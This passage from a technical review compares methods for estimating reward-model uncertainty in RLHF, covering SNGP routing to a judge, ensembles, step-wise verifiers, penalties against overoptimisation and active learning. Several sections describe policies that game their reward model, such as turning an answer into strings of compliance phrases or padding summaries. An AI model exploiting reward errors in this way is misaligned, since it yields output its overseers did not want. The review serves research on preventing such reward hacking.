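In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a preference model, which reads a prompt with two responses and outputs one number for how strongly it prefers the first. Because it never scores a response alone, it has no arbitrary constant to remove. They trained it from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,766 preference pairs from the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, entering each pair in both orders.

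The uncertainty comes from a spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP), a close relative of the last-layer Laplace method. Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch the distances between its inputs, so that distances between embeddings h say something about how different the inputs are. Xu and colleagues applied it only to the last transformer block. The embedding then passes through a layer of D = 4,096 random features,

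φ(h) = √(2/D) · cos(Wh + b)

where W and b are random and never change. The product φ(h)ᵀφ(h′) is approximately exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the two embeddings. It is 1 for identical embeddings, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. A linear head turns the features into a preference g. After training, one more pass through the data gives the uncertainty:

u = √( 1 + λ φᵀ H⁻¹ φ ),  where H = τI + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ

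This H is the earlier Laplace matrix with random features in place of embedding differences. Suppose that 100 training pairs share one embedding, the model gives each a 50% probability, τ is 1 and λ is 10. For a new pair with the same embedding, u is 1.18. At a distance of 1 from that embedding, u is 2.73, and at a distance of 3 it is 3.32, close to its upper limit.

The final prediction is g/u, which moves the probabilities of unfamiliar pairs towards 50% but never changes the winner. On RewardBench, the SNGP model was almost as accurate as an ordinary preference model trained on the same data, getting 87.3% of pairs right compared with 87.7%.

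Uncertainty was consistently higher on benchmark pairs than on HelpSteer2 pairs, so the method detects novelty. But the benchmark pairs were not very far from the training data. Xu and colleagues set τ to 0.001 and λ to 10, so by their formula a pair whose features had nothing in common with the training data would have an uncertainty u of about 100. Fewer than 2% of RewardBench pairs exceeded 1.45.

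### Sending uncertain pairs to a judge

If the uncertainty u is below a threshold, the system uses the preference model's prediction. Otherwise, it sends the pair to a stronger judge, DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model that writes out an analysis before choosing a winner. As a control, Xu and colleagues sent the judge the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

The evaluation used RM-Bench as well as RewardBench. RM-Bench's 11,943 comparisons test whether a reward model notices small differences in content without being swayed by differences in style. The table gives the percentage of these comparisons that the combined system got right.

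| Pairs sent to the judge | All domains | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 59.5 | 54.2 |
| 10.7%, most uncertain | 71.6 | 64.9 | 59.7 |
| 10.7%, at random | 70.0 | 63.6 | 57.2 |
| 26.7%, most uncertain | 76.6 | 73.8 | 68.7 |
| 26.7%, at random | 73.5 | 69.3 | 63.6 |
| 44.1%, most uncertain | 81.9 | 83.5 | 78.3 |
| 44.1%, at random | 77.1 | 76.8 | 69.9 |
| All | 88.1 | 95.7 | 87.8 |

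On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs to the judge raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.6%. Random routing reached 89.1%, and the judge alone reached 92.3%. The judge also took longer over the uncertain pairs, which suggests they were harder. Even so, uncertainty routing reached 89.2% in 245 seconds, while random routing needed 361 seconds to reach 88.2%.

Xu and colleagues also trained policies on the routed comparisons. When about 18% of comparisons went to the judge, the policy won 29.8% of its matches on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, compared with 28.5% under random routing. The confidence intervals are about plus or minus two points, so the difference could be due to chance.

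Random routing and the ordinary preference model were the only baselines. Xu and colleagues prefer SNGP partly because it needs one model and one pass. They discuss ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, LoRA ensembles and the last-layer width, but they ran none of them. They also didn't try sending the judge the pairs with predictions closest to 50%, which any preference model can identify without extra computation. They argue that a judge can't help much with near-ties, which is plausible, but without the comparison one can't tell how much the distance measure adds.

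### Did the uncertainty find errors or unfamiliar domains?

Xu and colleagues report rank correlations between uncertainty and accuracy of −0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on RM-Bench. These look weak partly because each prediction is either right or wrong, which limits how strong the correlation can be. About 12% of predictions on RewardBench are wrong, and at that rate the correlation would be only −0.56 even if every wrong prediction had higher uncertainty than every right one. The AUC, the chance that a random wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a random right one, is a clearer measure. The correlations convert to AUCs of roughly 0.69 on RewardBench and 0.64 on RM-Bench, where 0.5 is chance.

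Part of this could come from recognising the domain. On RM-Bench, the SNGP model got 91.2% of safety pairs right but only 54.2% of code pairs. If the four domains were equal in size, a rule that ranked pairs only by domain, with code as the most uncertain, followed by maths, chat and safety, would have an AUC of about 0.67, slightly better than the actual uncertainty. The same kind of rule would score about 0.63 on RewardBench, below the observed 0.69, so the uncertainty there probably carries some information beyond the category.

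The same doubt applies to the routing results. Sending a random 66% of the maths pairs to the judge would give 83.5% accuracy, the same as uncertainty routing achieved by sending 44.1% of all pairs. If the routing rule sent many maths pairs and few safety pairs, it could have gained its advantage in maths without picking out the wrong predictions there. A control that made as many random calls in each domain as uncertainty routing did would settle this, but the published tables don't show how the calls were split between domains.

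RewardBench's chat category offers better evidence. The judge alone got 95.5% of the chat pairs right, about the same as the preference model's 95.8%, so sending it more pairs could not by itself have helped. Uncertainty routing reached 98.3%, so it must have sent the judge pairs that the preference model had wrong and the judge had right, though the gain was only nine pairs. On safety, routing the uncertain pairs did worse than routing random pairs (90.0% against 91.6%), which suggests that the preference model was often wrong about safety pairs for which its uncertainty was low.

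Errors caused by style also seem harder to catch. On RM-Bench's hard subset, the SNGP model was right only 44.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. With 44.1% of all pairs sent to the judge, routing achieved 60% of the improvement that using the judge alone would have brought on this subset, compared with 94% on the easy subset. A reward model can learn to prefer a style from training data that contain many examples of it, so distance from those data does not help detect the resulting mistakes.

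### Disagreement among ten heads

Banerjee and colleagues compared ten reward models on RewardBench. The models are linear heads on one frozen Gemma backbone, so they form a shared-backbone ensemble. The researchers first trained the backbone with a single head on about 50,000 preference pairs. They then added nine more heads, froze the backbone, and trained the heads on half of the data. The last column of the table gives the error rates of the SNGP preference model for comparison.

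| Category | Variance of the preferred response's score (mean) | Variance of the score difference (mean) | Variance of the score difference (median) | SNGP model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 1.38 | 4.2% |
| Chat Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 26.2% |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.85 | 10.6% |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 10.0% |

The study measures how much the heads disagree, but it doesn't test whether they disagree most on the pairs they get wrong. It uses RewardBench's labels only to decide which score in each pair to subtract from the other, and it doesn't report how often the heads ranked the pairs correctly. Its later experiments train policies with a different ensemble and evaluate them with a gold model, which doesn't test this either.

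Neither this study nor *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, an earlier paper on the same ten heads, tests why the heads agree so closely on reasoning pairs. These comparisons may be familiar, because the training mixture includes UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems. Less reassuringly, the heads may agree because the backbone hardly distinguishes correct code from the buggy version it is paired with. About two thirds of the reasoning pairs are of this kind, and the two programs may differ by only a few characters. Halving the distance between two responses' embeddings cuts the variance of the linear heads' reward differences to a quarter, whatever the heads have learned.

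Choosing between these explanations requires the average size of the reward differences. A variance of 0.09 is a standard deviation of 0.3. If the heads score the correct program 3 points higher on average, nearly all of them rank it first, but if the average lead is 0.1 points, many of them score the buggy program higher.

The table also gives a reason to doubt that raw disagreement tracks error across categories. The heads disagreed most on chat pairs, where the SNGP model made the fewest mistakes. Many of those pairs contain one response from a strong model and one from a much weaker model, so the heads can agree on which response is better but disagree on how much better it is. This evidence is only suggestive because the error rates come from a different reward model.

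*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* treats the variance of the differences as genuine disagreement about preferences, because constant offsets would cancel. But some of that variance may be left over from the heads' random starting weights. Training took 2,060 steps with a learning rate that started at 0.00001 and then declined, so the optimiser could move each weight by only about 0.01. Random starting weights in such a head are usually about that size or larger.

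### Grading each step of a solution

A process reward model grades every step of a solution, which makes errors easier to locate than with a single score for the whole answer. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) tested uncertainty methods on this task in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*. Their ground truth came from PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked each step of GPT-4's solutions to competition problems. Although the labels are human judgments, the problems have definite answers. The test used 150 problems with 1,152 steps, of which 129 contained errors.

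The grader was Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, a language model that they prompted to say whether a step contained an error. One answer at a low sampling temperature served as its verdict. Ten further answers at a high temperature, each with its own written reasoning, supplied the uncertainty. The researchers' own method, CoT Entropy, averages the probability of an error over the ten answers and computes the entropy

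H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

An average p of 50% gives the maximum value, 0.69, and 10% gives 0.33. This measure was compared with four others and a random score. Naive entropy uses the probabilities of all the words in the answers, so differences in wording count as uncertainty. P(True) is the grader's estimate of how likely its verdict is to be true, given the ten alternatives. The two SEU measures use a separate embedding model to calculate how similar the ten answers are.

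| Uncertainty measure | AUC for wrong verdicts | Average F1 on the steps kept |
|---|---|---|
| CoT Entropy | 0.680 | 0.50 |
| SEU with MiniLM embeddings | 0.661 | 0.43 |
| SEU with NV-Embed embeddings | 0.616 | 0.47 |
| Random | 0.521 | 0.40 |
| Naive entropy | 0.408 | 0.38 |
| P(True) | 0.329 | 0.43 |

The F1 score combines the share of flagged steps that are wrong with the share of wrong steps that the grader flags. The last column averages this score over cutoffs that keep the most confident 30% to 100% of steps. CoT Entropy came first on both measures, though its AUC lead over the better SEU result is within the variation between runs. P(True) ranked the verdicts backwards, and reversing its order would give an AUC of 0.671, nearly as good as CoT Entropy's.

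These scores depend more on false alarms than on missed errors. The grader's accuracy of 77.4% and F1 score of 0.40 imply that it caught roughly 87 of the 129 faulty steps, missed 42, and wrongly flagged about 218 good ones, so over 80% of its mistakes were false alarms. An uncertainty measure could get a good AUC by detecting these false alarms while missing most of the 42 faulty steps that the grader accepted, which are the mistakes a policy could exploit.

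Ye and colleagues also split the entropy into two parts. They call the average entropy within each answer aleatoric and the remainder, which reflects disagreement between answers, epistemic. The epistemic part predicted mistakes almost as well as the total and better than the aleatoric part. But all ten answers come from one set of weights, so their disagreement shows only how much the verdict depends on the line of reasoning. If the grader misunderstands a theorem, all ten answers can repeat the error.

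*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses one of the methods covered earlier, an ensemble of anchored heads on a shared backbone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The system sends a solution to a second language model, QwQ-32B, for labelling if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the heads' average prediction has less than 95% confidence or the standard deviation of their predictions is above 0.005. The researchers tested the resulting model on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution.

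With half of the 100,000 solutions labelled, the model reached an F1 score of 0.673, the same as when trained on all of them, and beat random selection by 3.3 points. Using both criteria worked better than using either alone. When the heads' disagreement was the only criterion, results improved as heads were added, up to about 32.

This is indirect evidence, because the study doesn't report whether the heads disagreed more on steps that the model graded wrongly. The selection rule may also have helped by favouring longer solutions, which contain more labelled steps. For example, if every step had a 10% chance of counting as uncertain, the system would select a two-step solution 19% of the time and an eight-step solution 57% of the time. The random baseline apparently matched the number of solutions but not the number of labelled steps.

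### Which methods have faced verifiable answers

No published study seems to compare any two of the five families on verifiable answers alone. *RewardUQ* comes closest because it uses RewardBench, whose reasoning pairs each contain a correct and an incorrect solution. However, the ranking scores in *RewardUQ* are averaged over all four RewardBench categories.

| Family | Evidence on mathematics or code |
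|---|---|
| Full ensembles | None |
| Shared-backbone ensembles | Part of *RewardUQ*'s average; choosing solutions to label in Duan and colleagues; disagreement without errors in Banerjee and colleagues |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Part of *RewardUQ*'s average |
| Laplace and last-layer methods | Part of *RewardUQ*'s average; SNGP against random routing in Xu and colleagues |
| Epistemic neural networks with an epinet | None |

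RM-Bench's maths and code pairs would suit the missing comparison. Reporting AUC separately for each domain would prevent a method from scoring well just by detecting that a prompt is about code.

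## Optimising a penalised reward and scoring the result with a gold model

Most research on uncertainty in reward models uses a less direct test. Researchers subtract the uncertainty from the reward, optimise the result by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and score the resulting responses with a gold model. Yang and colleagues give an example of the failure this penalty should prevent. They trained a policy for a long time against a small reward model, then asked it for an example of a company that gives back to the community. The answer soon turned into a string of phrases about ensuring integrity, compliance and quality. Its learned reward was 7.1 and its gold reward was −0.9. If the uncertainty is high for such a response, subtracting enough of it removes the policy's incentive to produce that response.

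A higher gold reward does not prove that the uncertainty was informative, because a penalised ensemble can also do better for other reasons.

### Three rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning an ensemble's scores r₁ to r_K into one reward:

mean: r̄ = (1/K) Σ rₖ

worst case: min rₖ

variance-penalised: r̄ − λ · (1/K) Σ (rₖ − r̄)²

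Suppose three reward models score four responses to the same prompt, and λ is 0.5.

| Response | True reward | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 2 | 2.2, 2.0, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Bad answer that fools one model | 1 | 5.0, 1.0, 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| Unusual good answer | 3 | 4.5, 2.8, 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 2.34 |
| Bad answer that fools all three | 0 | 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.10 |

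The first model alone overrates the second answer by 4 points. Averaging cuts the error to 1.3 points but still ranks that answer above the sound one. Both conservative rules rank it well below. The worst-case rule also ranks the unusual good answer below the sound one, so a conservative rule can mark down good answers too. No rule helps with the last answer, which all three models overrate.

Other studies subtract a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the variance. If every reward doubles, the standard deviation doubles too, but the variance quadruples, so λ has to be halved for the variance penalty to keep the same ranking.

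The arbitrary constants in the models' rewards can change the choice of response under the two conservative rules, but not under the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues used a centring penalty to counter these constants. The training recipe that Coste and colleagues describe has no such penalty, so their comparison may have put the conservative rules at a disadvantage.

### Two other reasons for a higher gold reward

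Averaging the rewards from several models improves accuracy even if the disagreement between them is ignored. If five models have independent errors with equal variance, the variance of their average error is a fifth of a single model's. A fair test of uncertainty therefore compares the penalised reward with the plain mean of the same ensemble. Comparing it with a single reward model mixes the effect of the penalty with the effect of averaging.

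The uncertainty penalty may also work by keeping the policy close to the starting model. Reward models tend to disagree more as a policy drifts, so penalising disagreement discourages drift. The usual drift penalty, β log(π/π₀), does this without an ensemble, where π and π₀ are the probabilities of a response under the policy and the starting model. To show that uncertainty adds something, an experiment has to compare the uncertainty penalty with a drift penalty whose β has been tuned.

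Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, give a reason to expect an uncertainty penalty to act differently from a drift penalty. Suppose training has raised the probability of a bad answer from one in a million to two in a million. With a β of 0.1, the drift penalty for that answer is 0.1 × ln 2, or 0.07 points, the same as for an excellent answer whose probability had doubled. If the reward model overrates the bad answer by several points, the drift penalty barely offsets the error, whereas an uncertainty penalty could be large.

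### Best-of-n sampling

The main experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and their reward models had between 7 million and 7 billion parameters. Coste and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy from the Pythia family, reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences. The policy generated two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled the pairs. In one version of the data, they then flipped 25% of the labels at random. Each full ensemble had five members, which used the same data and differed only in the seed for the reward head and the order of the pairs.

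For best-of-n sampling, the policy wrote 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. A common measure of how hard such a search pushes is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is an upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy. It is 8.4 for n = 12,500 and 3.2 for n = 64.

With clean labels, all three rules improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average single model, and with noisy labels by up to about 75%. With noisy labels, the gold reward eventually began to fall as n grew under the mean rule, but not under the two conservative rules. Still, the mean rule already gave most of the gain. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the gold model scored each ensemble's final policy above policies based on single reward models, with 25% of the labels flipped.

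| Optimisation | Reward model size | Mean | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 12,500 | 7 million | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| Best of 12,500 | 44 million | 57.8 | 58.2 |
| Best of 12,500 | 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2 | 63.1 |

In best-of-n sampling with the two larger reward models, averaging alone accounts for about 95% of the lead over an even split, compared with 68% for the smallest model.

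Eisenstein and colleagues found even less benefit from the penalty. They trained on human labels and used a larger model, T5-XXL, as the evaluator. The five members of their fine-tuning ensembles shared one pretrained model, while each member of their pretraining ensembles had its own.

With 3-billion-parameter reward models and 64 summaries to choose from, a single reward model's choice beat the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time. Choosing by the mean score of a fine-tuning ensemble raised this to 87.3%, and the mean of a pretraining ensemble raised it to 90.0%. A penalty of one standard deviation, subtracted from the mean, lowered these figures slightly, to 87.2% and 89.5%. On a dialogue task with 32 candidates, the penalty lowered the win rates more, from 80.5% to 78.8% for the fine-tuning ensemble, close to the single model's 77.9%, and from 81.6% to 79.7% for the pretraining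 ensemble. Across both tasks and three model sizes, the largest gain from the penalty was one percentage point.

Varied pretraining helped because it exposed more of each model's overestimates. The single 3-billion-parameter models gave an average reward of 2.88 to the summaries they had picked from 64 candidates. Other reward models with the same pretraining gave those summaries 2.63, and reward models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. A fine-tuning ensemble can therefore detect less than half of the overestimate that a pretraining ensemble detects, and both may miss a part that all the models share.

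This result supports Gleave and Irving's advice to vary the pretraining, but it doesn't show that the disagreement is useful as a penalty. The members' errors partly cancel in the mean, and they cancel more when the members are more varied.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can produce responses quite unlike the reward models' training data, whereas best-of-n sampling can choose only among the starting policy's responses, which resemble that data. If one of five reward models overrates a new kind of response by 10 points and the others score it correctly, the mean still overrates it by 2, and the policy will learn to write it. A penalty on disagreement should therefore matter more in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n sampling, and it did in Coste and colleagues' experiments. With PPO, the variance penalty beat the mean by 8 percentage points for the smallest reward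 model and 7 for the largest.

In their experiments without a drift penalty, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with little loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the policy then ended with a much lower gold reward.

In the main experiment with 44-million-parameter reward models and noisy labels, each method used the drift weight that gave it the best final gold reward. The variance-penalised policy still won 63.0% of its comparisons with single-model policies, so tuning the drift penalty did not remove its advantage. The mean rule worked best with a weight of 0.1, ten times the weight chosen for the conservative rules. This suggests that the variance penalty partly replaced the drift penalty.

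Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance between the reward models during training. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the mean, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty. This shows that the policy responded to the penalty, but not that low variance meant low error, since a policy will usually learn to reduce anything that lowers its reward.

Zhai and colleagues ran the mean control with an ensemble of five LoRA adapters. They used the small open models OPT-350M for the reward model and OPT-1.3B for the policy, which they trained to summarise Reddit posts. A gold model with 6 billion parameters relabelled the training pairs. Maximising the mean reward led to significant overoptimisation, and subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean eliminated it over four seeds. The penalised policy had a lower learned reward and a higher gold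 reward than the unpenalised one, as one would expect if the penalty had steered it away from overrated responses.

Their main comparison with ordinary RLHF is harder to interpret because the ordinary version used a single, fully fine-tuned reward model, whereas the new version used an ensemble, an uncertainty penalty and a different form of drift penalty. They repeated that comparison on a dialogue task with 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. The gold model there had more training data than the reward model it was used to check, but it was smaller, with only 3 billion parameters.

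Eisenstein and colleagues provide the most complete check because they trained policies with several drift weights for each rule. The table gives the evaluator's average reward at each rule's best weight. The penalised versions subtract one standard deviation. The reward models had 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion parameters.

| Task and reward model size | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | Fine-tuning ensemble, penalised | Pretraining ensemble, mean | Pretraining ensemble, penalised |
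|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.36 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 2.04 | 2.02 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.17 | 2.37 | 2.40 |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 1.83 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 2.32 | 2.56 | 2.48 | 2.65 | 2.69 |

The mean of an ensemble beat a single model in every row. Also penalising disagreement improved the result in five of the twelve comparisons, worsened it in six and made no difference in one. The largest improvement was 0.09 and the largest decline was 0.19. Averaging accounted for nearly all of the benefit once the drift penalty was well chosen.

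Penalising uncertainty may help only when the drift penalty is too weak, though the evidence is mixed. Coste and colleagues found the clearest advantage with little or no drift penalty, but Eisenstein and colleagues' results with a weak drift penalty don't clearly support the idea. With the smallest reward models on the dialogue task and a drift weight of 0.025, all their policies overoptimised. Penalising uncertainty raised the fine-tuning ensemble's score from 0.04 to 0.24 but lowered the pretraining ensemble's from 1.22 to 0.64.

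The studies also differ in the size of the penalty, the source of the labels and the reward models' accuracy, so they don't isolate the cause. A penalty based on the last-layer width also gave mixed results, with a clearer gain on summaries than on dialogue.

### LoRA adapters and small heads

To make the members of their LoRA ensemble more diverse, Zhai and colleagues stack the members' A matrices, which map a layer's input to a small number of dimensions, into one tall matrix and reward a high value of

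‖A‖* / ‖A‖_F

The numerator is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and the denominator is the square root of the sum of their squares. If five members each have a single row of length 1 and the rows are identical, the matrix has one non-zero singular value, √5, and the ratio is 1. If the rows are instead at right angles to one another, the matrix has five singular values of 1, and the ratio is 5/√5, or about 2.24. The term therefore pushes the adapters to respond to different directions in the input, though this does not guarantee that their errors differ.

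The Bradley-Terry part of the ensemble's loss uses only the members' average reward. One member can score a training response a point too high and another a point too low without increasing this part of the loss. Training on the labels therefore doesn't encourage the members to agree on the training pairs, whereas it would if each member had its own loss. This weakens the usual reason for treating disagreement as a sign of missing data.

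The diverse ensemble's uncertainty was a better gauge of the policy's progress during training than a plain LoRA ensemble's. The plain ensemble's uncertainty rose steeply while the policy was still improving and then levelled off, so it barely separated good responses from overoptimised ones. The diverse ensemble's uncertainty rose gradually throughout. But as with the last-layer width, a rise that follows the policy's progress over a training run does not show which responses are wrong at any one time.

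Averaging also improved accuracy here. With Llama 2, one fully fine-tuned reward model got 68.5% of test pairs right, the plain LoRA ensemble 71.0% and the diverse one 72.0%. With the smaller OPT model, the figures were 69.4%, 69.7% and 69.7%. Zhai and colleagues also report slightly lower calibration errors for the ensembles, but all the values lie between 0.48 and 0.52. This is suspiciously close to what one would get by comparing predictions near 50% with a frequency of 100%, a mistake that arises when the preferred response always comes first.

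*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared full ensembles, linear heads on a shared backbone, and LoRA adapters, each with three members. Its policy and reward models started from the same 7-billion-parameter Llama model. It used GPT-4 as the judge instead of a gold model and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses to those of a GPT-3 baseline.

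Every kind of ensemble improved on a single reward model when the members' rewards were simply averaged, both in best-of-n sampling with up to 200 candidates and with PPO. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean made no significant difference for the several multiples tried, with either the heads or the adapters. This is weak evidence against penalising disagreement in general, because a standard deviation from three members is very noisy. But uncertainty explains none of the reported improvement.

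Full ensembles and LoRA ensembles did best in best-of-n sampling, and LoRA did best with PPO. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions, the policies trained with LoRA ensembles scored 4.35 on average and those trained with linear heads 4.20, with error margins of 0.12 and 0.10. The difference is too small to settle the order. (The same table gives 4.16 for a full ensemble, although the text says that Zhang, Chen and colleagues could not run PPO with one.)

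The training procedures also differed. LoRA adapters alone performed poorly on a backbone that had never learned to predict rewards, so the researchers first trained the whole backbone with several linear heads on a noisy preference dataset, then trained the adapters and their heads on human preferences. The linear-head ensemble used both datasets without this second stage. LoRA's advantage could come from training last on the human labels, from extra flexibility or from greater diversity. *UMM-RM* (2025), a later paper on reward hacking, cites a finding that LoRA ensembles work better, apparently from this comparison, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a claim.

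### A penalty that leaves the mean unchanged

The Laplace approximation makes it easier to isolate the effect of uncertainty. In the linearised version, the mean reward is still the original model's prediction, so averaging doesn't improve it before the penalty is applied. If the penalised reward selects better responses, the uncertainty must have improved the ranking.

Yang and colleagues tested this in nearly the same setting as Coste and colleagues, with the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy, the 7-billion-parameter gold model and 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Their reward model was a 70-million-parameter Pythia model with LoRA adapters. Without a penalty, the gold reward rose and then fell as n increased. Subtracting the Laplace uncertainty gave considerably better results. The penalty grew with n, as expected if a larger search finds less familiar responses.

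The variance worked slightly better as a penalty than the standard deviation, especially for small n. One possible reason is that some uncertainty is common to all responses to a prompt. Suppose this common part has a variance of 4, and one response has an additional, independent variance of 1. With a variance penalty of weight k, the common part cancels out when responses are compared, so that response is penalised by k more than the others. With a standard deviation penalty of the same weight, the common part reduces this difference to 0.24k, because the standard deviation only rises from 2 to 2.24.

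Averaging several LoRA reward models also beat the single model by a wide margin, and applying the Laplace penalty to that ensemble improved the result further. The ensemble without the penalty used the plain mean, so this comparison isolates the effect of the penalty. It does not show whether Laplace uncertainty is better than disagreement, because Yang and colleagues did not test the same ensemble with a disagreement penalty.

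These are the clearest positive results for uncertainty in best-of-n sampling, but they come from one small reward model and one gold model. Yang and colleagues plot them for a range of penalty weights, so a user would still need a way to choose the weight without seeing the gold reward. The uncertainty estimate may also have worked by tracking something simple, such as repetition or unusual length, that a rule needing less compute could detect. Yang and colleagues claim in their conclusion that the method achieves the highest gold reward in reinforcement learning too, but their results section covers only best-of-n sampling.

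### Errors that every member shares

Coste and colleagues report that their conservative rules practically eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. Their setting favoured that result, because the gold model produced the labels and the mistakes added to them were random. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and reached a less optimistic conclusion. Using 770-million-parameter reward models, they looked for ways in which policies changed dramatically during training and found five that an ensemble did not prevent.

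On the dialogue task, about half of the final answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human preference data. Summaries became twice as long and copied much longer passages from the original post. When the policy instead trained for factual consistency, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid contradicting the source. These changes appeared with both single reward models and the ensemble, even though each ensemble member had its own pretraining seed.

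These counts show that the policy had moved far beyond the preference data in directions the reward models agreed on. They don't measure error directly, because a list or a long summary isn't necessarily bad. The ensemble runs that Eisenstein and colleagues plot also used the mean. A penalty would have worked only if the members had disagreed about how much to reward these features, and their similar behaviour makes that unlikely.

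Ensembles tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad responses. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the shared errors to policies that move far from that boundary. They suggest that Monte Carlo dropout and epistemic neural networks may fail in the same way, because neither directly measures distance from the training data, but they did not test either method.

### The rules as baselines in 2025

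Later work treats these rules as baselines. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes EPPO, which penalises changes in the total size of the activations as they pass through the policy's last layer. The paper compares EPPO with ensembles and other remedies on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows EPPO's lead over each alternative, which is its win percentage minus its loss percentage, so a smaller lead means a stronger alternative.

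| Alternative | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue | AlpacaFarm | Summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO, single reward model | 69 | 68 | 56 | 53 | 62 |
| PPO with drift penalty | 48 | 25 | 31 | 39 | 36 |
| Ensemble mean | 55 | 55 | 41 | 32 | 46 |
| Ensemble worst case | 33 | 50 | 22 | 38 | 36 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 49 | 52 | 28 | 16 | 36 |
| Weight-averaged reward model | 45 | 42 | 34 | 20 | 35 |

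The two conservative rules did better than the ensemble mean in seven of eight comparisons, which supports the idea that using disagreement improves on averaging alone. But a single reward model with an ordinary drift penalty did equally well on average, as did a weight-averaged reward model. Weight averaging merges the weights of several trained models into one, so it provides no estimate of disagreement.

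These comparisons are indirect because Miao and colleagues compared each alternative only with their own method. The ensemble policies also appear to have been trained without a drift penalty, so the results don't show whether combining an ensemble with a penalty would have beaten either one alone, as it did for Coste and colleagues.

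## Using uncertainty to choose which comparisons to label

Active learning is a second indirect test of an uncertainty estimate. If the estimate identifies gaps in what the reward model has learned, labelling the most uncertain pairs should improve the model faster than labelling random ones. Gleave and Irving found that it did not, but several later studies report needing far fewer labels.

In most of these studies, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, and an algorithm picks two for a rater to compare. The outcome depends on both the uncertainty estimate and the rule for picking the pair.

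### Two rules for choosing a pair

Information-directed selection looks for the comparison with the most informative outcome. Dwaracherla and colleagues call their version infomax. For every possible pair of candidates, it computes the probability that one response beats the other under each head of an ensemble. It then picks the pair for which this probability varies most between heads. A related rule maximises the mutual information between the label and the model's weights:

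I = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(pₖ),  where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Here pₖ is head k's probability and p̄ is the average over the K heads. If four heads all give 50%, I is zero, because the label would be a coin flip whichever head is right. If two give 90% and two give 10%, I is 0.693 − 0.325, or about 0.37.

Double Thompson sampling looks for the best response instead. It draws one head at random and takes the candidate that head scores highest, then does the same with a second draw. If the two candidates are the same, it redraws the second head. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' version, it redraws up to 30 times, and if the candidates still match, it picks the second response at random. Responses that no head ranks first are therefore rarely compared.

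Suppose four heads score four candidates as follows.

| Candidate | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| D | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

The chance that A beats B is 73% under two heads and 27% under the other two. The chance that C beats D is 95% or 5%, depending on the head, so infomax sends C and D to the rater. That label would settle the heads' largest disagreement, but every head scores both responses low. Double Thompson sampling compares A with B, because each head ranks one of them first.

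### A tenfold saving with simulated labels

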